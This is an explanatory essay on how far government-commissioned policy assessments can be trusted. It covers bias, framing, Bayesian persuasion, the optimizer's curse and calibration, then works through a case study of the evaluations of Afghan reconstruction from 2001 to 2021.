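# How reliable are government-commissioned assessments of whether a policy will succeed?

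## What a commissioned assessment is and how it can mislead

A commissioned assessment is a study that a government body orders or pays for to find out whether a policy can work, will work or is working. Ministries order these studies before building a tram line or licensing a reactor, while a programme is running, and sometimes years later, when a legislature wants to know what the spending achieved. The body that orders the study, called the commissioner, sets its question and usually controls its publication. Civil servants carry out some of these studies, and consultancies, universities and national laboratories do much of the rest.

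The UK government has detailed manuals for assessing policies, which divide the work into appraisal and evaluation. The *Green Book* (2026) defines appraisal as assessing the costs, benefits and risks of different options before anyone approves one. Evaluation starts after approval. The *Magenta Book* (2026) covers process evaluation (whether the policy is running as intended), impact evaluation (what changed, and how much of the change the policy caused) and value-for-money evaluation (whether the benefits justified the cost). An appraisal is a forecast, so even a careful one can be wrong because events turn out differently. An evaluation measures results, but the evaluator also has to work out what would have happened without the policy, which nobody saw. In work on AI models, "evaluation" has a narrower meaning, which is a test of what a model can or will do.

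The UK government gives two reasons to evaluate, learning and accountability, and concedes that balancing them can be difficult in practice. Officials who want to improve a programme need to hear bad news about it, but they may be less keen on that news when they have to answer to auditors and parliamentary committees.

### Three questions inside the word "feasible"

A favourable appraisal often concludes that a policy is "feasible", meaning that it can meet a stated standard under stated conditions. The word means very little if the appraisal omits the standard and the conditions. For example, a ministry may plan to build a hundred schools in a poor district so that its children learn to read. Calling the plan feasible could mean that someone could build the schools in two years, that this ministry could do so with the engineers and contractors it has, or that the children would then learn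 to read. Any of these can be true without the next being true, since the ministry may have no engineers, or it may build the schools but have no teachers for them.

On paper, British guidance separates whether a policy can be delivered from whether it would achieve its aim. An option must be affordable, firms must be able to provide the inputs ("supplier capacity and capability"), and there must be robust arrangements to deliver, monitor and evaluate it ("achievability"). The "theory of change" covers whether the policy would achieve its aim, by setting out the chain of cause and effect from inputs to outputs to outcomes. An output is what a programme delivers, such as a school, and an outcome is the change it was meant to cause, such as children who can read. The UK government prefers objectives that name outcomes, and tells officials not to simply assert that the inputs will produce them.

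Yet the same guidance also shows how an assessment can leave out a question for a good reason. Its example is a programme to build a railway to a badly connected town, which includes a project to install new signals. Whoever appraises the signals need not ask whether the town needs a railway, because that was already decided at the programme level. This is sensible, since it avoids repeating the same argument for every project. But if the case for the railway was weak, sound appraisals of the individual projects won't reveal it, and a minister can still truthfully tell parliament that every component passed.

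A policy succeeds only if it is technically possible, the government can carry it out, and it achieves its aim. Merging these questions makes success look more likely than it is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of proposals are technically possible, the government could carry out 70% of those, and 60% of those carried out would achieve their aim. Then about 40% of proposals would succeed (0.95 × 0.70 × 0.60), even though an engineer could honestly call 95% of them feasible.

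### What a favourable verdict is worth

With the same 40% starting point, 40 out of 100 such proposals would succeed. In this example, assessors call 95% of those 40 feasible, but they are lenient with the other 60 and call 70% of them feasible too.

| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called feasible | 38 | 42 | 80 |
| Called not feasible | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

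Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance of success after a favourable verdict:

(0.95 × 0.40) / (0.95 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.38 / 0.80 = 47.5%

A favourable verdict raises the chance of success only from 40% to 47.5%, which hardly justifies the fee. An unfavourable verdict is much more informative. Only two of the 20 proposals that get one would have worked, so the chance drops to 10%.

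If the assessors become stricter and pass only 20% of the bad proposals, while still passing 95% of the good ones, 50 proposals get a favourable verdict and 38 of them would succeed. A verdict of "feasible" now means a 76% chance of success. The ratio between the two pass rates determines how much a favourable verdict raises the odds of success. In the lenient case the ratio is 95 to 70, which multiplies the odds by about 1.4. In the strict case it is 95 to 20, which multiplies them by 4.75. Someone reading a favourable study should therefore want to know how often the same people, using the same methods, would have passed a proposal that was going to fail.

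### Why assessors pass bad proposals

Most people first suspect that incentives bias these assessments, since the consultant wants another contract and the department wants its programme to go ahead. The extreme case is strategic misrepresentation, which means deliberately skewing a forecast to win approval or money, but the pressure that researchers report in surveys is often subtler.

People can be overconfident without having a motive to be. Overconfidence means stating more certainty than one's record of being right supports. A related problem, optimism bias, is an unintended tendency to predict lower costs, shorter schedules and larger benefits than occur. In the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the form of this bias that affects planners the planning fallacy. People expect their own project to go faster and cost less than similar projects usually do, even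 when they know how those projects usually go.

The Behavioural Insights Team's *A review of optimism bias, planning fallacy, sunk cost bias and groupthink* (2017) traces the planning fallacy mainly to what psychologists call the inside view. Planners base the forecast on their plan, which by definition leaves out setbacks. They also judge risks one at a time. Ten steps that each have a 95% chance of success look safe individually, but if they are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60%. Planners also overrate their own control. In one experiment, researchers told traders at London investment banks that pressing certain keys might raise the price of an artificial stock. The keys did nothing, but the traders rated their own performance as if they worked. Employers gave the traders most prone to this illusion lower marks for risk management and contribution to profits. The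 best-known remedy is reference class forecasting, which bases predictions on the recorded results of similar finished projects instead of the plan's details.

The review also gives figures for large British public projects over the twenty years to 2002. On average, capital spending was 47% above the original estimate, operating spending was 41% above, and construction took 17% longer. Benefits fell short by only 2%. These figures appear under the heading "optimism biases", but they measure the gap between estimate and result, and a department that deliberately underestimated its costs would produce the same gap. The small shortfall in benefits is also odd, because general optimism should inflate estimated benefits about as much as it lowers estimated costs. Perhaps officials checked the benefits less carefully than the costs, but the averages alone can't show which explanation is right.

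Selective framing means choosing the question, comparison, cases or summary so that true statements leave a misleading impression. It is the hardest of the three to catch because every statement in the study may be true. For example, an appraisal compares a proposal with "business as usual", which is what would happen if current arrangements continued. The UK government warns that overestimating the costs and risks of business as usual makes action look too attractive, and underestimating them does the reverse. This can happen even when all the figures for the proposal itself are accurate.

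An assessment's brief can mislead readers, as its baseline can. The review that the Department for Transport commissioned from the Behavioural Insights Team covered three biases: optimism bias (with the planning fallacy as a variant), attachment to sunk costs, and groupthink. The choice was reasonable, because these biases have a large research literature and seemed likely to appear in the department's own processes. But all three are honest failings, so readers will not find out from the review whether transport officials ever deliberately shaded their numbers.

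### Choosing the test

Incentives and framing can also work together without anybody lying. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow 2011) proves this with a model of a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to get the verdict right, so she convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants to convict every defendant, guilty or not. He chooses the investigation, including its forensic tests, witnesses and questions, but the law requires him to report the full result.

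If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he chooses a test that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30 defendants in 100. He can get more convictions with a less accurate test, designed to incriminate every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Of 100 defendants, the 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones then get an incriminating result. The judge knows all this, but an incriminating result still means a 50% chance of guilt, which just meets her standard. She therefore convicts 60 defendants in 100, although she knows that 70 are innocent.

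The prosecutor can distribute the judge's beliefs as he likes, as long as they average out to the true rate of guilt, which is 30%. Here she puts the chance of guilt at 50% in 60% of cases and at zero in the other 40%, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about 70 of every 100 defendants. After the prosecutor's scrupulously reported investigation, she correctly convicts 30 and correctly acquits 40, which is also 70. The investigation produces twice as many convictions as a perfect test would, but no more correct verdicts than acquitting everyone.

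Put a spending department in the prosecutor's place and a finance ministry in the judge's. The ministry approves anything with at least an even chance of success, and 40% of proposals would succeed. A department free to design its own pilot would like one that passes all the good proposals and two-thirds of the bad ones, perhaps by running it in the easiest district with the best staff. Then 80 proposals in 100 get approval and half of them work. That is very nearly the lenient study in the table above. (The lenient study is slightly too lenient, as it happens. Its favourable verdict means 47.5%, and a ministry that held to its rule would say no.)

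Kamenica and Gentzkow also work out when this trick works. When the decision-maker has a limited number of options, it generally works if she would otherwise refuse and there is some evidence that the other side would like her to have. A yes-or-no approval that would otherwise be refused fits these conditions well, but other decisions may not, so an interested commissioner does not always want a blurred test. In a second example, a lobbyist commissions a study to influence a politician who can set a policy anywhere on a sliding scale, so there is no threshold to aim at. The lobbyist does best with either a fully revealing study or none, depending on how far his own preferred policy changes with the facts. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that this seems to conflict with the common observation that industry-funded studies favour the industry. They suggest that the audience may not be fully rational,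 that lobbyists may be able to distort results afterwards, or that real payoffs differ from the simple ones in the example.

The model generously assumes that the decision-maker knows which test the other side chose. Medical trials come close to meeting this assumption, since researchers must register the design before they enrol a patient. But a minister or journalist with a ten-page summary may not know how easily the pilot could have failed. In the model, a judge who is exactly 50% sure of guilt after an incriminating result could decide either way, so even a little further evidence would improve her decisions. For a government, this means that a cheap independent check is worth most right after a favourable result.

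### Honest estimates that disappoint

Even if the assessors have no stake in the outcome, their estimates are right on average, and the framing is fair, the chosen policy will still tend to fall short of its forecast.

The decision analysts Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed why the proposal with the highest estimated benefit tends to be overestimated. Suppose five proposals are equally good, and the estimate of each one's benefit has an independent, unbiased, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 20 points. The government picks the proposal with the highest estimate, which is the one with the most favourable error. The largest of five independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.16, so the winning estimate is on average 1.16 × 20, or about 23 points, too high. With thirty proposals, it would be about 41 points too high. The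 UK government recommends a shortlist of around five options, so the example is plausible, although one of the five is business as usual and real options are seldom equally good.

The effect weakens when one option really is better than the rest. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that, with three options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard errors when the options are equal, 0.54 when their true values lie one standard error apart, 0.21 at two and 0.07 at three. A simulation error in their original paper had put the middle two figures at 0.22 and 0.05, which made the effect appear to fade faster than it does.

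The statistician Gelman (2026) explains in *The optimizer's curse* that picking the option that looks best is still right, and only the naive estimate of its value is too high. A reader compared this to the winner's curse in contract bidding, where the lowest bidder has very likely underestimated the cost, and Gelman agreed that the mathematics is similar. Governments can face both problems when they choose the option with the highest forecast and then the contractor with the lowest price.

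The remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for proposals of its kind, by a larger fraction when the estimate is noisier. If true values vary around an average of 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and the estimate's standard error is also 20, the estimate should get a weight of 20² / (20² + 20²), or one half. A forecast of 140 should then be adjusted to 120.

### Telling the causes apart

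If an auditor finds that a programme cost 50% more than its appraisal estimated, the overrun alone does not show why. The appraisers may have deliberately shaded the estimate or been honestly optimistic, the appraisal may have been framed in a way that favoured the programme, or the programme may have been chosen because its estimate happened to be too low.

Documents are the best evidence of shading. If officials privately held a higher estimate than the one they published, honest optimism can't explain the difference. Comparing insiders with outsiders is weaker evidence than it looks, because people with a stake in a project also have the inside view, and the Behavioural Insights Team reports that people are more optimistic about projects they are more deeply involved in. A better comparison holds involvement fixed and varies the reward, by checking whether the same planners forecast differently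 once approval is safe, or when an overrun comes out of their own budget.

If planners are overconfident, their private and published figures should agree, and they should act on those figures, for example by hiring for the short schedule and then being unprepared when the work takes longer. Errors should also appear where nobody stood to gain, including ranges so narrow that results fall outside them on both the pessimistic and optimistic sides. To detect selective framing, a reader can check each statement and then try a fairer baseline or a wider question. If every statement is accurate but the new frame reverses the verdict, the verdict depended on the framing. Showing that someone chose the frame on purpose would require the drafts and the original terms of reference.

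The optimizer's curse can be distinguished from bias by having the same team estimate the winning option again from fresh data after the choice. If luck inflated the first estimate, the second will be lower on average, whereas a biased team's second estimate will be about as optimistic as its first.

### Keeping score

Judging whether a type of assessment is reliable requires many examples, each with a recorded result. The simplest measure is the average error, such as the 47% for British capital spending. It shows whether estimates tend to be too high or too low, but it can hide large errors that cancel out. An office whose estimates are 50% too high half the time and 50% too low the other half has an average error of zero.

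The natural check on forecasts of success or failure is calibration, the match between stated confidence and results. Claims made with 90% confidence should prove true about 90% of the time. The Behavioural Insights Team cites a large study in which a third of managers of new businesses put their chance of failure at zero and 81% put their chance of success at 70% or higher. According to official British figures, around half of the businesses founded in 2012 had failed by 2015. The comparison is rough because the two groups are different, but the gap is large.

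A useful assessor must be calibrated and also able to separate successes from failures, which the two pass rates measure. Someone who gave every proposal in the table a 40% chance would be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between them. A common way to combine both qualities is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. Saying 40% every time scores 0.24. The lenient assessors score 0.22 if they state the true success rates for their verdicts, 47.5% for "feasible" and 10% for "not feasible", and the strict ones score 0.11 if they do the same. But if the lenient assessors claim 90% confidence whenever they write "feasible", their score worsens to 0.36, and a commissioner who believed them would be worse informed than one who applied the 40% base rate to every proposal.

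The data for all these scores is hard to get. The 20 proposals that the lenient assessors rejected never go ahead, so nobody finds out that two of them would have worked. This makes excessive pessimism almost impossible to detect. Nobody can calculate the rate at which the assessors pass bad proposals either, because 18 of the bad ones are missing from the record. Records can be thin even for projects that governments do build. The UK government's *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan* still lists wider coverage and better quality of major-project evaluation among its ongoing commitments.

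The public mostly hears about the famous failures, which are a biased sample. Ten notorious disasters may all have had favourable studies behind them, but this is weak evidence against the studies. Projects needed a favourable study to be approved, so the ten most successful had one too.

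## Rebuilding Afghanistan, 2001 to 2021

After an American-led coalition drove the Taliban from power in late 2001, the United States and its allies spent nearly twenty years trying to build an Afghan state that could govern and defend itself. The Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021. Congress had created the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) to audit the work. In its final report in December 2025, SIGAR put American spending on reconstruction at about $148 billion, excluding the cost of the fighting. Few people dispute that the policy failed in its main aim. It is less obvious that its assessors failed too, because they told governments quite different things over those years.

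The rebuilding began in a hurry, and donors relied largely on assumptions instead of a formal appraisal. The political scientist Christoph Zürcher has evaluated Afghan aid for several governments. His written statement to the German parliament, *Stellungnahme* (2023), lists five assumptions behind Germany's civilian work: that aid could be effective during a war, that the Afghan state wanted reform, that the state had the minimum capacity to carry it out, that "stabilisation" projects could produce more security and legitimacy, and that the Taliban had little popular support. German officials hardly re-examined any of these after the Petersberg conference of 2001, and all five turned out to be wrong. If the policy needed all five to be true, and each independently had a generous 80% chance, the chance that all were true was about one in three.

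American officials similarly expected security assistance, economic growth, accountable government and social inclusion to produce stability. As late as 2018, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) maintained that all its Afghan programmes would contribute to stability because they addressed the main causes of the conflict. SIGAR's *The Risk of Doing the Wrong Thing Perfectly* (2021) found no convincing evidence in the agency's strategy that this was plausible.

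### Seven earlier cases

The best-known early study of whether such a project could work came from RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US military. *America's Role in Nation-Building* (Dobbins, McGinn and colleagues, 2003) compared seven American attempts to build democracies after conflicts and applied the lessons to Iraq, which the United States had just invaded. Its lead author, the diplomat James Dobbins, had represented the United States at the Petersberg conference.

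RAND probably funded the 2003 study itself, so it was probably not a commissioned assessment in the strict sense. The study's document number ends in "RC", the suffix RAND gives to research it funds itself, whereas work for the Air Force or the Pentagon has the client's code. The private Smith Richardson Foundation sponsored a later volume in the series, *The Beginner's Guide to Nation-Building*. But the 2003 study reached officials. Paul Bremer, who ran the occupation of Iraq, wrote in an endorsement that he had kept a copy handy since arriving in Baghdad, according to the Open University of Israel's *חדש על המדף*, a list of new library books.

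*America's Role in Nation-Building* defines success as an enduring transfer of democratic institutions. RAND studied the seven cases it considered the most important since 1945 in which American military power had supported democratization. They varied widely in resources and results. RAND left out the Philippines because that attempt was meant to take generations, and Austria because its lessons would resemble those of Germany and Japan. It also left out Korea, Vietnam and four smaller Cold War interventions, on the grounds that they were shorter and had more limited political aims.

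| Case | Years | Peak US troops | RAND's verdict in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 1945–1952 | 1.6 million | Very successful |
| Japan | 1945–1952 | 350,000 | Very successful |
| Somalia | 1992–1994 | 28,000 | Not successful |
| Haiti | 1994–1996 | 21,000 | Not successful |
| Bosnia | from 1995 | 20,000 | Mixed |
| Kosovo | from 1999 | 15,000 | Modest success |
| Afghanistan | from 2001 | 10,000 | Too early to tell |

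In his summary of the study, Dobbins (2003) concluded that the main difference between the better and worse cases was the level of effort, measured in time, soldiers and money. Relative to population, the United States and its allies had put 25 times more money and 50 times more troops into Kosovo than into Afghanistan. Dobbins thought this accounted "in significant measure" for Kosovo's better results. No imposed democracy had taken hold in less than five years. His lesson for Afghanistan was that starting with little money and few troops produces little security, democracy or growth.

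For Iraq, the team scaled up the earlier cases. Matching Kosovo's troop levels would have taken about 500,000 soldiers, when the coalition had roughly 150,000 in Iraq. Matching Bosnia's aid would have taken $36 billion over two years, and matching Afghanistan's only $1 billion. Dobbins wrote that democratic nation-building can work given enough resources, but that even the United States could not generate or sustain 500,000 troops or $36 billion. So the study called the task feasible under a condition that its lead author did not expect anyone to meet. A careful reader would have taken this as a warning about Iraq, but an official who read only that nation-building can work could have taken it as encouragement.

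The evidence for the level-of-effort finding is also weaker than it looks from the numbers. Seven cases are too few to separate the effect of effort from the effects of their other differences, and Japan doesn't fit the finding well. It received less aid per person than Haiti and about as much as Afghanistan, yet it became one of the two clear successes. Dobbins explained Japan's success by its homogeneous population, its cooperative officials and the completeness of its defeat, all of which were in place when the occupation began. Governments may also put more effort into places where they expect to succeed, in which case effort would correlate with success even if it did little to cause it.

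RAND's most important omission was Vietnam. At the peak, the United States had more than 500,000 soldiers in South Vietnam, or about 30 for every thousand inhabitants, compared with about 20 in Kosovo, and it still lost. RAND excluded Vietnam because it was studying the aftermath of conflicts and the Vietnam War was still going on. But the war in Afghanistan was still going on too, and Dobbins himself described a low-level counterinsurgency campaign there. Including Vietnam would have added a case in which a very large effort failed completely.

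Later events partly tested the theory that success depends on the level of effort. Congress appropriated around $15 billion a year for Afghan reconstruction between 2010 and 2012, or roughly $500 per Afghan per year. Kosovo received a little over $800 per resident in its first two years, which is about the same annual rate after inflation. The comparison is rough because much of the Afghan money went to the army and police. Troop numbers never came close to Kosovo's level relative to population. In 2011 about 140,000 foreign soldiers were serving in a country of nearly 30 million people, or just under five per thousand. Afghanistan therefore received about as much money per person as Kosovo, but ten years late and with a quarter as many soldiers per person, and its democracy did not take hold. Defenders of the theory can still say there were too few soldiers, but they could say the same after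 almost any failure, which is a weakness of the theory.

### The country or the effort

RAND took local conditions into account. Dobbins listed earlier experience of democracy, economic development and national homogeneity among the factors that make nation-building easier, and called effort the most important of the *controllable* factors. Limiting the comparison to controllable factors is reasonable for a commander who already has the job, but a president deciding whether to attempt nation-building needs to know about the uncontrollable ones at least as much.

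*Forced to Be Free?* (2013), by the political scientists Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten, is a statistical study of seventy cases in the twentieth century in which foreign powers replaced a government. Downes and Monten argued that earlier work had concentrated on what the intervening country did and had not properly accounted for how interveners choose their targets. They found that sponsoring elections and reforming institutions was not enough. Interventions rarely produced democracy unless the country was already fairly rich and homogeneous and had some experience of representative government. Afghanistan in 2001 was ethnically divided and among the poorest countries in the world, and it had only a brief and weak history of elected parliaments.

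The economist Christopher Coyne reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning in *After War* (2008). He argued that outsiders know what a working democracy looks like but not how to create the habits and shared expectations that make people cooperate within one. On this view, more money can make things worse because it gives local factions more to fight over.

These studies came too late for the decisions of 2001, and statistical averages can't prove that any particular attempt will fail, but they do change the initial estimate of its chances. Four of the seven cases in RAND's sample had gone at least partly well, including two great successes from the 1940s. A reader of Downes and Monten would have started from a much lower success rate for a country like Afghanistan.

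### The reviews of 2009 and after

By 2009 the Taliban were gaining ground, and the new American president, Barack Obama, ordered fresh reviews. The first, led by the former CIA officer Bruce Riedel, reported in March. It narrowed the stated goal to defeating al-Qaeda but recommended a well-resourced counterinsurgency campaign, which still required the Afghan government to become effective. In August General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander, warned that unless the insurgents' momentum was reversed within twelve months, it could become impossible to defeat them. He later asked for about 40,000 more troops.

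Karl Eikenberry, the American ambassador in Kabul and a former commander there, disagreed in cables to Washington that November. He argued that President Hamid Karzai was not an adequate strategic partner, and that more American troops would make the Afghans more dependent. McChrystal also regarded corruption and bad government as grave threats. The two men differed on whether an American campaign could change how Afghans were governed, and neither had much evidence, because no earlier phase of the war had tested it. Obama sent 30,000 more troops and announced they would start coming home in July 2011.

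Over the next two years, National Intelligence Estimates, which combine the judgements of the American intelligence agencies, were gloomier than the military's progress reports. According to press accounts, commanders objected to the 2010 estimate because its information stopped around October, before the new troops had had their full effect. A year later, the agencies doubted in their next estimate that the security gains would last, and the commander in Afghanistan and the ambassador attached a written dissent.

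The commanders' objection was fair in principle, because people on the ground do see things first. But the commanders were also assessing their own campaign, which the intelligence agencies did not run. Events eventually supported the agencies' pessimism, although they too expected the final collapse later than it came. According to press reports in June 2021, the agencies thought the Afghan government might fall six months or more after the Americans left, but it fell before the last American troops had gone.

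There is some direct evidence that data were altered to make the war appear to be going better than it was. In 2019 the *Washington Post* published interviews that SIGAR had conducted for its studies of the war. Bob Crowley, an army colonel who had advised commanders on counterinsurgency in 2013 and 2014, told the interviewers that every data point was altered to present the best picture possible. One officer's recollection doesn't establish how common this was, but he was describing changes to the data rather than just optimism.

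### How a project could succeed and achieve nothing

Most reporting on Afghanistan probably misled without being falsified. SIGAR explained why in its 2021 study of monitoring and evaluation at USAID, the State Department and the Defense Department. Officials generally counted a project as a success if the contractor delivered what it had agreed to and met its targets for certain indicators. They rarely checked whether the deliverables had contributed to the goal that justified the project, so an agency could do "the wrong thing perfectly".

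One USAID project, for instance, aimed to reduce opium poppy growing by giving farmers in the north, east and west of Afghanistan other ways to earn a living. Partway through, the project dropped the indicators directly related to poppy growing. After that, even accurate reports on its farming activities could not show whether farmers grew less poppy.

Officials also treated the rate of spending, known as the "burn rate", as a sign of progress. Spending is an input, so it doesn't show whether a programme is working, and spending faster leaves less time to check what the money buys. An official judged by the burn rate has a reason to approve a large road contract quickly and no reason to stop a bad one. The evaluations that Zürcher reviewed for the German government described programmes that spent quickly because speed counted as success. Afghan ministries could not absorb the money, and some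 of it enriched local power brokers, which added to the corruption that other programmes were trying to reduce.

SIGAR put much of the blame on pressure from above to show gains, which it found discouraged candid assessment and often led to selective or overly positive reporting. Agencies also measured what was easy to measure, and had too few people to do more. In 2011, USAID had so few contracting officers that matching the government's average ratio of officers to dollars would at one point have meant sending almost all its overseas staff to Afghanistan.

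In March 2013 SIGAR asked the three agencies to name their ten most and ten least successful reconstruction projects, judged by their contribution to American strategic goals, and to explain how they had chosen them. They had still not answered in 2021. An agency that knew which of its projects worked could have answered within weeks, so either the agencies didn't know or they preferred not to put the answer in writing.

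SIGAR has its own bias, because Congress created it to find waste and it has little to report when it finds none. Its independence from the agencies is an advantage when it contradicts their claims of success, but doesn't guarantee that the projects it chose to audit were typical.

### Measuring stability village by village

The main exception to this pattern came from USAID itself, which hired a consultancy, Management Systems International, to run a study called Measuring Impacts of Stabilization Initiatives (MISTI). Stabilisation projects were mostly small works, such as culverts, wells and school repairs, meant to win villagers over to the government. SIGAR described MISTI as a unique attempt at assessing impact.

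Between 2012 and 2014, interviewers surveyed tens of thousands of villagers in each of five rounds. They asked about security, local government, services and support for the Taliban, and the researchers combined the answers into an index of stability. The researchers compared how the index changed in villages that had received projects and in similar villages that had not. If, to use invented figures, the index rose from 50 to 54 in the first group and from 50 to 53 in the second, a report based only on the project villages would show a gain of four points. Three of those points would have come without the projects, so the projects' effect would be one point.

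The results were awkward for USAID. In the interim findings, villages with projects scored lower on stability than comparable villages without them. Some villages under Taliban control became more favourable to the Taliban after receiving American-funded projects. The strategy depended most on success in areas outside government control, but the projects did better where the government was already in charge.

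Zürcher's review suggests that insurgents who controlled an area could either attack a project or let it go ahead, tax it and take credit for making it possible. If they let a well be built, for example, villagers would have had good reason to be grateful to the Taliban.

USAID did not assign projects to villages at random, so villages with and without projects may have differed in ways that matching on known characteristics missed. People in a war zone may also tell an interviewer whatever seems safest, which could depend on who controls the village. But these problems do not obviously favour one result. Unlike a count of finished wells, MISTI could have produced a negative answer, even though the agency that paid for it had good reason to want a positive one. However, MISTI started surveying when the surge was already ending, too late to have much influence on the decisions that had committed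 the money.

### What 148 evaluations found

In September 2018 Germany's development ministry commissioned a review of what evaluators had learned about aid to Afghanistan. *Meta-Review of Evaluations of Development Assistance to Afghanistan, 2008 – 2018* (Zürcher 2020) covered 148 English-language studies, found by searching six databases and the websites of donor governments, international bodies and selected charities. Thirty-two studies made it into the most rigorous group. Two researchers read each candidate for that group independently, and a study normally qualified only if both agreed that it had made a credible attempt to measure what would have happened without the project.

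| Who commissioned the studies | Studies | Rigorous impact evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| SIGAR | 56 | 0 |
| Multilateral bodies | 37 | 6 |
| Academic or independent | 23 | 19 |
| Asian Development Bank | 13 | 0 |
| Bilateral donors | 13 | 2 |
| Charities (NGOs) | 6 | 4 |

(The last column adds up to 31, one short of the total Zürcher gives elsewhere.) Academics and other independent researchers produced 19 of the rigorous studies, and donor governments commissioned only two. Stabilisation had 11 rigorous evaluations and health had nine, but general governance and economic development had none.

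Health projects usually worked. Access to basic care improved, and child and maternal mortality fell. Many more boys and girls attended primary school, although the quality of teaching remained poor. Small rural works such as roads and irrigation improved daily life but did not produce lasting growth or jobs. Large infrastructure projects ran late and over budget. They were often built, but the Asian Development Bank doubted that any would last.

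Attempts to change how the Afghan state worked rarely succeeded. The review found no clear case of a highly successful programme for building government capacity. When a ministry did improve, the gains often depended on foreign consultants and well-paid returning Afghans, and were likely to be lost when those people left. Projects that aimed to change relations between men and women had no discernible effect, although literacy classes and kitchen gardens brought women modest benefits. Stabilisation projects mostly failed, and some made violence worse.

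The rigorous evaluations were useful for isolating an effect and identifying its limits. For example, they found that the National Solidarity Program, which gave villages money for projects chosen by elected councils, improved services, but improved attitudes towards the government only in reasonably secure villages. It had little effect on economic growth or local governance. A study that only averaged results across all villages would have missed the difference that security made, which MISTI also found.

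The eleven country evaluations by individual donors covered whole aid programmes, relied mostly on documents and interviews, and usually could not measure impact. They acknowledged that their monitoring was weak, and on programmes for women they typically reported outputs but doubted the outcomes. Donors had been asking for more time since the early 2000s, and many were still asking fifteen years later. SIGAR's audits dealt mainly with efficiency and whether projects met their objectives, and they reported most on corruption, waste and aid that attracted violence. They could establish that an agency had no evidence for a claimed success, but this did not establish that the project had no effect.

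All three kinds of study found that stabilisation programmes brought little benefit. This shared finding deserves more trust than the result of any one kind, because one method tends to produce results that favour donors and another tends to reveal their failures. The negative finding on governance is less certain. Zürcher explained that "never worked" meant that the 148 reports contained no evidence of success. Since there was no rigorous study of the general governance programmes, a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

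Zürcher also doubted that unpublished evaluations contained many successes, because donors are eager to share good news. This is plausible, and it implies that the published studies are, if anything, too favourable. However, none of the 148 studies in the review judged a project to be irrelevant, which is a reason to be suspicious of evaluators. Afghanistan needed almost everything, so every project met some need, and donors could not use relevance ratings to decide where to put their money. He proposed judging relevance by need and the probability of success together.

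The review is itself a commissioned assessment, and it is critical. In the foreword, the ministry wrote of "huge development achievements", but a few pages later Zürcher called the overall results "sobering" and wrote that the international community had repeatedly overestimated its own capacity. He had worked for the ministry several times before, which might make a researcher careful, but he doesn't seem to have lost work over the criticism. IOB, the evaluation office of the Dutch foreign ministry, later commissioned him to extend the research to Mali and South Sudan. He was also one of the evaluators for *Ressortgemeinsame strategische Evaluierung des zivilen Engagements der Bundesregierung in Afghanistan* (Atal, Berchtold and colleagues, 2023), which advised the German ministry to be realistic about the limits of its influence.

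The ministry had asked about the experience of donors in general, so most of the criticism fell on the whole aid community. In 2023, after the Afghan government had collapsed, Zürcher first told parliament outright that the findings also applied to Germany.

The review came too late to influence anything in Afghanistan. But Zürcher told parliament that earlier evaluations had reached similar conclusions, and that most observers could see the weak results in governance and stabilisation at some point between 2012 and 2016. Germany responded from about 2017 by planning no new large infrastructure projects, moving work into safer cities and paying more into a multilateral trust fund. The fund could still spend large sums, although many evaluations doubted that it built up the Afghan state as intended. According to Zürcher, these changes were meant to keep spending at the same level despite the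 worsening security. Of the €3.31 billion that Germany spent between 2013 and 2021, 61% went to stabilisation, human rights, governance and the rule of law, where aid had the least effect. The evaluations had been reasonably accurate, but the government used them to adjust its methods and did not change its goals.

### How sure officials tend to be

Zürcher attributed this partly to politics, because Germany wanted to be a good ally and its politicians wanted to continue the mission. He also mentioned groupthink and assumptions that nobody rechecked, neither of which requires bad faith. A large study suggests that overconfidence is common among people who do this kind of work.

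The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman asked about 2,000 national security officials, many of them at military colleges, to estimate the chance that various statements about international affairs were true. The officials came from more than forty NATO members and partner countries. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Friedman compared over 60,000 of their estimates with the facts. Statements that they gave a 90% chance of being true were true less than 60% of the time.

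The Brier score, on which lower is better, shows how much this overconfidence matters. If claims made with 90% confidence prove true 60% of the time, they score 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9², or 0.33. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% every time would score 0.25. The officials did know something, since 60% is better than chance, but on such claims their overconfidence outweighed the value of what they knew.

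A few minutes of training noticeably improved officials' scores. The training warned them about overconfidence and showed them how people like them usually performed. This result is encouraging because the training costs almost nothing. It is also evidence against the idea that officials overstate their certainty only to help their careers, since the training didn't change their career incentives.

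The study is a limited guide to Afghanistan. Officials answered quick questions alone, whereas a real assessment takes months and is revised by many people. Those revisions might correct individual errors, or they might remove doubts from the text. Friedman also did not test the people who planned the Afghan war. His results make honest overconfidence a likely part of the explanation, but they don't show how large a part.

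### Was the forecast wrong, or the execution?

Some defenders of the policy argue that the plan could have worked but governments carried it out badly. The United States sent few troops at first and shifted its attention to Iraq in 2003. Staff left after short postings, often just as they had learned the job. Obama announced the start of the withdrawal in the same speech as the surge, and in 2020 the Trump administration agreed on an American exit with the Taliban without including the Afghan government in the talks. RAND (2007) criticized policymakers for improvising in Afghanistan and Iraq without systematically learning from earlier operations. Even Zürcher believed that better planning and implementation could have improved results in the difficult sectors.

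If poor execution were the main cause, though, it would probably have damaged most programmes in roughly the same way. But the same donors, facing the same wars and corruption, did fairly well in health and primary schooling and badly at reforming ministries and courts. Clinics are easier to run, since a charity can staff one without the help of a hostile official, but a good forecast would have taken that into account.

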